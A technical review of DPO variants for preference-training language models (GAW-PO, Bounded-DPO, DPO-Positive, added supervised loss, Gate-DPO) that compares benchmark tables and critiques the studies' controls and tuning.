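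Computing the factors takes about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run, although later runs on the same data can reuse them.

### Less penalty or better-placed penalty?

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT for one epoch on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. They ran two controls at β = 0.002, where GAW-PO did best. One control gave every rejected token the same factor, 0.489, and the other drew each token's factor at random between 0 and 1. The table also includes a variant of GAW-PO that sorts the chosen gradients into two clusters and uses each cluster's average instead of one average for the whole dataset. HumanEval+ is a coding benchmark.

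| Factors on rejected tokens | HumanEval+ | BBH | MMLU | Average of 11 | Average without HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 68.8 | 44.4 | 66.8 | 39.9 | 37.0 |
| GAW-PO | 75.4 | 67.8 | 70.0 | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| GAW-PO, two clusters | 63.0 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 46.6 | 45.0 |
| Uniform, 0.489 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 45.7 | 44.1 |
| Random | 53.9 | 64.0 | 67.9 | 44.5 | 43.5 |

Ordinary DPO lost almost all of its performance at this β, so halving the penalty was enough to prevent the collapse. The uniform factor also gave about three quarters of GAW-PO's improvement over the starting model. The learned factors beat the uniform factor by 2.09 points and random factors by 3.36 points.

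More than half of the 2.09 points comes from HumanEval+. The two-cluster variant places the penalty by the same principle but scores about 12 points lower there, so that benchmark seems very sensitive to small changes in training. The gains of 2 to 3 points on BBH and MMLU are more convincing because they hold in both versions of GAW-PO. Better placement of the penalty therefore seems to help, but by less than the 2.09 points suggest.

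The random control is also noisier than it needs to be. Its factors range from 0 to 1, while the learned ones stay between 0.27 and 0.73, and the extra noise could itself hurt performance. Shuffling the learned factors among the tokens of each response would have tested only whether it matters which token gets which factor. The controls also didn't include other uniform factors, so 0.489 may not be the best constant.

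### Why halving the penalty helps

With a uniform factor c, the bracket in the DPO update becomes

Multiplying the rejected term by a factor c between 0 and 1 gives a weighted average of two gradients. The gradient of the chosen response's log-probability has weight 1 − c, and the original difference between the chosen and rejected gradients has weight c: ∇ log π(chosen) − c · ∇ log π(rejected) = (1 − c) · ∇ log π(chosen) + c · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

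Shrinking the rejected term thus amounts to mixing supervised training on the chosen response into DPO. In the notation of the previous section, a pair's update now lowers the probability of its chosen response only if c · a·b exceeds |a|². At a cosine of 0.85 and c = 0.489, this requires the rejected gradient to be 2.4 times as long as the chosen one, compared with 1.18 times without shrinking.

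The drawback of shrinking the rejected term is that an update may no longer widen the gap between the two responses. In the earlier example with three responses, a factor of 0.4 raises the chosen log-probability by 0.2 and the rejected one by 0.4, so the gap narrows.

The factors also change the weight, but this hardly matters at β = 0.002, where a gap of 100 nats lowers the weight only from 0.50 to 0.45. Until the gaps reach several hundred nats, ordinary DPO at this β is close to the DPO paper's unlikelihood baseline with α = 1, and the uniform control is close to that baseline with α = 0.489. Ordinary DPO collapsed, while the uniform control worked well, at least for the roughly 1,600 updates in this experiment. So a fading weight isn't the only way to avoid collapse in a run of ordinary length.

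The comparison with DPO is less careful than the controls. At β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and DPO averaged 41.02 with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. When Dutulescu and colleagues varied β with both methods at 10⁻⁵, the two performed similarly at the larger values of β, so the learning rate may explain much of the 0.97-point gain. In that sweep, DPO did best at β = 0.02, and GAW-PO at β = 0.002 beat every DPO run. This is better evidence for GAW-PO than the gain at β = 0.1, although DPO might have tolerated a smaller β at a lower learning rate.

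### Bounded-DPO

Another approach shrinks the rejected term as the trained model assigns the rejected response less probability. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with λ times its probability under the trained model plus (1 − λ) times its probability under the reference model.

Write x for the rejected response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO uses log x as the rejected log-ratio, and Bounded-DPO uses log(λx + 1 − λ). Differentiating with respect to log x gives the factor on the rejected term:

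λx / (λx + 1 − λ).

At λ = 0.5, the value Cho and colleagues recommend, the weight is x/(x + 1), half of NPO's weight at β = 1. The table shows what happens as the rejected log-ratio falls, with β = 0.1 and the chosen log-ratio held at zero.

| Rejected log-ratio | Factor on the rejected term | Weight, Bounded-DPO | Weight, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
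| −3 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The rejected term nearly disappears once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 3 nats, which is 0.01 nats per token for a 300-token response. It returns if other updates make the rejected response more likely again. The weight changes too. The rejected response can add at most 0.07 to the margin, however unlikely it becomes, so after this fall the weight depends almost entirely on the chosen response. Bounded-DPO therefore soon comes close to chosen-only training with a fading weight, and at λ = 0 it would be exactly that. Cho and colleagues regard λ = 0 as undesirable, but a run with that setting would show how much the short-lived rejected term contributes.

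With a single pair, the chosen response's probability provably can't fall below (1 − λ) times its reference value as long as the loss never rises. At λ = 0.5, this limits the fall in its log-probability to 0.69 nats. The guarantee doesn't extend to real datasets, where the average loss can fall while the loss on individual pairs rises.

In a toy task, a small network assigned probabilities to four responses for each of four prompts, and two responses per prompt never appeared in the training pairs. DPO lowered the probability of the rejected responses, but some of the unseen responses gained probability. Bounded-DPO moved the probability to the chosen responses, as expected from its loss, which is lowest when the chosen response has all the probability.

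Cho and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback for the IFEval tests and on UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, for GSM8K. They included two methods that strengthen the chosen side instead. DPO-Positive penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability, and the other adds an ordinary supervised loss to DPO.

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
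| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO leads DPO by 1.6 to 2.5 points. Each figure comes from one run, and the standard error of accuracy on IFEval's 541 prompts is close to 2 points, so the consistent lead is stronger evidence than any single gap. Tuning was fairly even, since every method used β = 0.1, the better of two learning rates and its best number of epochs. But Cho and colleagues also compared values of Bounded-DPO's λ on these same two benchmarks, while DPO's β stayed fixed.

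### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024, before most of the work on likelihood displacement. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen log-ratio is negative:

m = β · [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − λ · max(0, −log-ratio of chosen)].

When the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the method is identical to DPO. Below that point, the chosen log-ratio is multiplied by 1 + λ, which makes the chosen term 1 + λ times as strong as the rejected one. Cho and colleagues used λ = 5, so the chosen term becomes six times as strong.

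The penalty also raises the weight. Suppose the chosen log-ratio is −2 and the rejected one is −7, with β = 0.1. DPO has a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.378, while DPO-Positive has a margin of −0.5 and a weight of 0.622. DPO-Positive's chosen term is almost ten times as strong as DPO's, and its rejected term is 1.65 times as strong. So a better score with DPO-Positive can't show that a weaker push on rejected responses helps.

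Cho and colleagues object that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen probability is close to zero. In log-probability, however, the sixfold ratio applies as soon as the response drops below its reference level. A more practical limitation is that, in their toy run, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen responses' probabilities from falling but barely raised them, which makes sense because the penalty switches off at the starting point.

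### Adding a supervised loss

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) added a supervised loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. They divided the supervised loss by the response's length and multiplied it by a weight α. They generated many solutions to each problem with Llama-2-70B-Chat, paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that didn't, and trained the model on the pairs. The full method repeats this process several times, but the ablation uses only the first round. ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions.

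| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Chosen-only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Chosen-only, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The combination scores highest on all three tests. On GSM8K, it beats both DPO and chosen-only training by a wide margin. On MATH, chosen-only training gives most of the gain, while on ARC-Challenge, DPO does. Doing the supervised training first and DPO afterwards doesn't work as well as using both losses together.

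Pang and colleagues suggest that the added loss helps by preventing displacement. On GSM8K, the probability of the chosen solutions fell under DPO and rose with the added loss. But on MATH, it rose slightly even under DPO, and accuracy still didn't improve, so preventing displacement can't explain the whole benefit.

The supervised loss is outside the logistic function, so it can change the values of DPO's weight but not the formula for that weight. Its own coefficient stays constant throughout training, at 1/200, or 0.005, for a 200-token solution with α = 1. At β = 0.1, DPO's coefficient starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.005 when the weight is a tenth of its starting value. The supervised loss is therefore a small addition at first and matters more as DPO's coefficient shrinks.

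Cho and colleagues argue that the added supervised loss outweighs DPO's chosen term at least tenfold under common settings and pulls the model far from the reference. Their calculation doesn't divide the supervised loss by length. With that division, the supervised loss in this example starts at a tenth of DPO's chosen term. Two papers can therefore both report α = 1 but use very different mixtures.

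Plain DPO may also have been at a disadvantage in the GSM8K test because it was tuned less. Pang and colleagues tried four values each of α and β and settled on α = 1 and β = 0.1, but they describe no separate search for plain DPO. The 11-point gap is probably too large for tuning alone to explain, though the 2-point gap on ARC-Challenge is weaker evidence. They also caution that the model generated nearly all of its own training solutions, and that the added loss may not be necessary when the responses come from other models.

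### What recent training recipes do

Developers have widely adopted the added supervised loss. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which describes a Chinese family of language models, calls the loss crucial to performance and gives it a coefficient of 0.2, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The models' developers also exclude end-of-response tokens from the DPO loss, since the chosen and rejected responses both contain them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining the DPO and supervised losses for reasoning tasks, and gives settings that weight them equally in TRL, an open-source training library.

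A newer ablation supports adding the supervised loss. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with responses that the model generated during training. Adding the supervised loss raised DPO's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.5 to 45.7. Training on the chosen responses alone scored 43.1. Adding the supervised loss to four losses that compare groups of responses instead of single pairs gave gains of 0.7 to 3.2 points.

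These figures use each run's best checkpoint, which hides part of the effect. Several runs without the supervised loss improved at first and then collapsed, while the runs with it kept improving. All methods used the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 5 (a large value because Leng and colleagues divide each log-ratio by the response's length). The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether a different β would have stabilised plain DPO.

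### Reducing the penalty on unlikely responses

*Gradient-Gated DPO* targets the squeezing effect. Its method, Gate-DPO, penalises a rejected response less once it is unlikely, by multiplying its log-ratio by

g = σ(50 · (s − 0.1)),

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected tokens' current probabilities. The factor is 0.99 when this mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. A second version looks at the response's least likely tokens, using the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, and its factor never falls below 0.44. Both versions apply stop-gradient to the factor.

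The table gives changes in nats for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on HH-RLHF. The last column covers irrelevant and scrambled text.

| Training | Gap between responses | Chosen responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gate-DPO, mean probability | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

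Gate-DPO reversed the fall in the chosen responses' log-probability, but IPO's result suggests that rebalancing the terms isn't the main reason. IPO changes only the weight, yet it reached the same gap as the first version of Gate-DPO and achieved 11 nats of that version's 13-nat improvement over DPO. Much of the benefit may come from widening the gap less, though the gate does seem to add something, particularly for unrelated text.

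The gate also keeps the weight higher, as DPO-Shift's factor does. Over the first 4,500 training examples, the average weight on held-out pairs fell by 44% with DPO and by 25% with the first version of the gate. A run with a constant factor equal to the gate's average, roughly 0.65, would test whether it matters which responses get the smaller penalty. DPO-Shift applies one factor to all pairs, but it can't serve as this control because nobody matched its factor to the gate's average.

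The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate study with the same model, data and training budget, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 4.8 nats under DPO, compared with 11.9 in the earlier result, and rose by 3.5 under the first version of Gate-DPO, compared with 1.2. The evidence on text quality is even weaker. AI judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, and both DPO and Gate-DPO often produced repetitive text.

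Every method in this study used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but that doesn't make the comparison fair, since the best β differs between losses. Even comparing loss values can be misleading. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports two DPO runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with β at 0.01 and 0.02 and the learning rate scaled in inverse proportion. After the first epoch, their validation losses were within 0.005 nats of each other, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3 to 4. A larger β or an earlier checkpoint might therefore have given ordinary DPO much of the stability that the gate provided.
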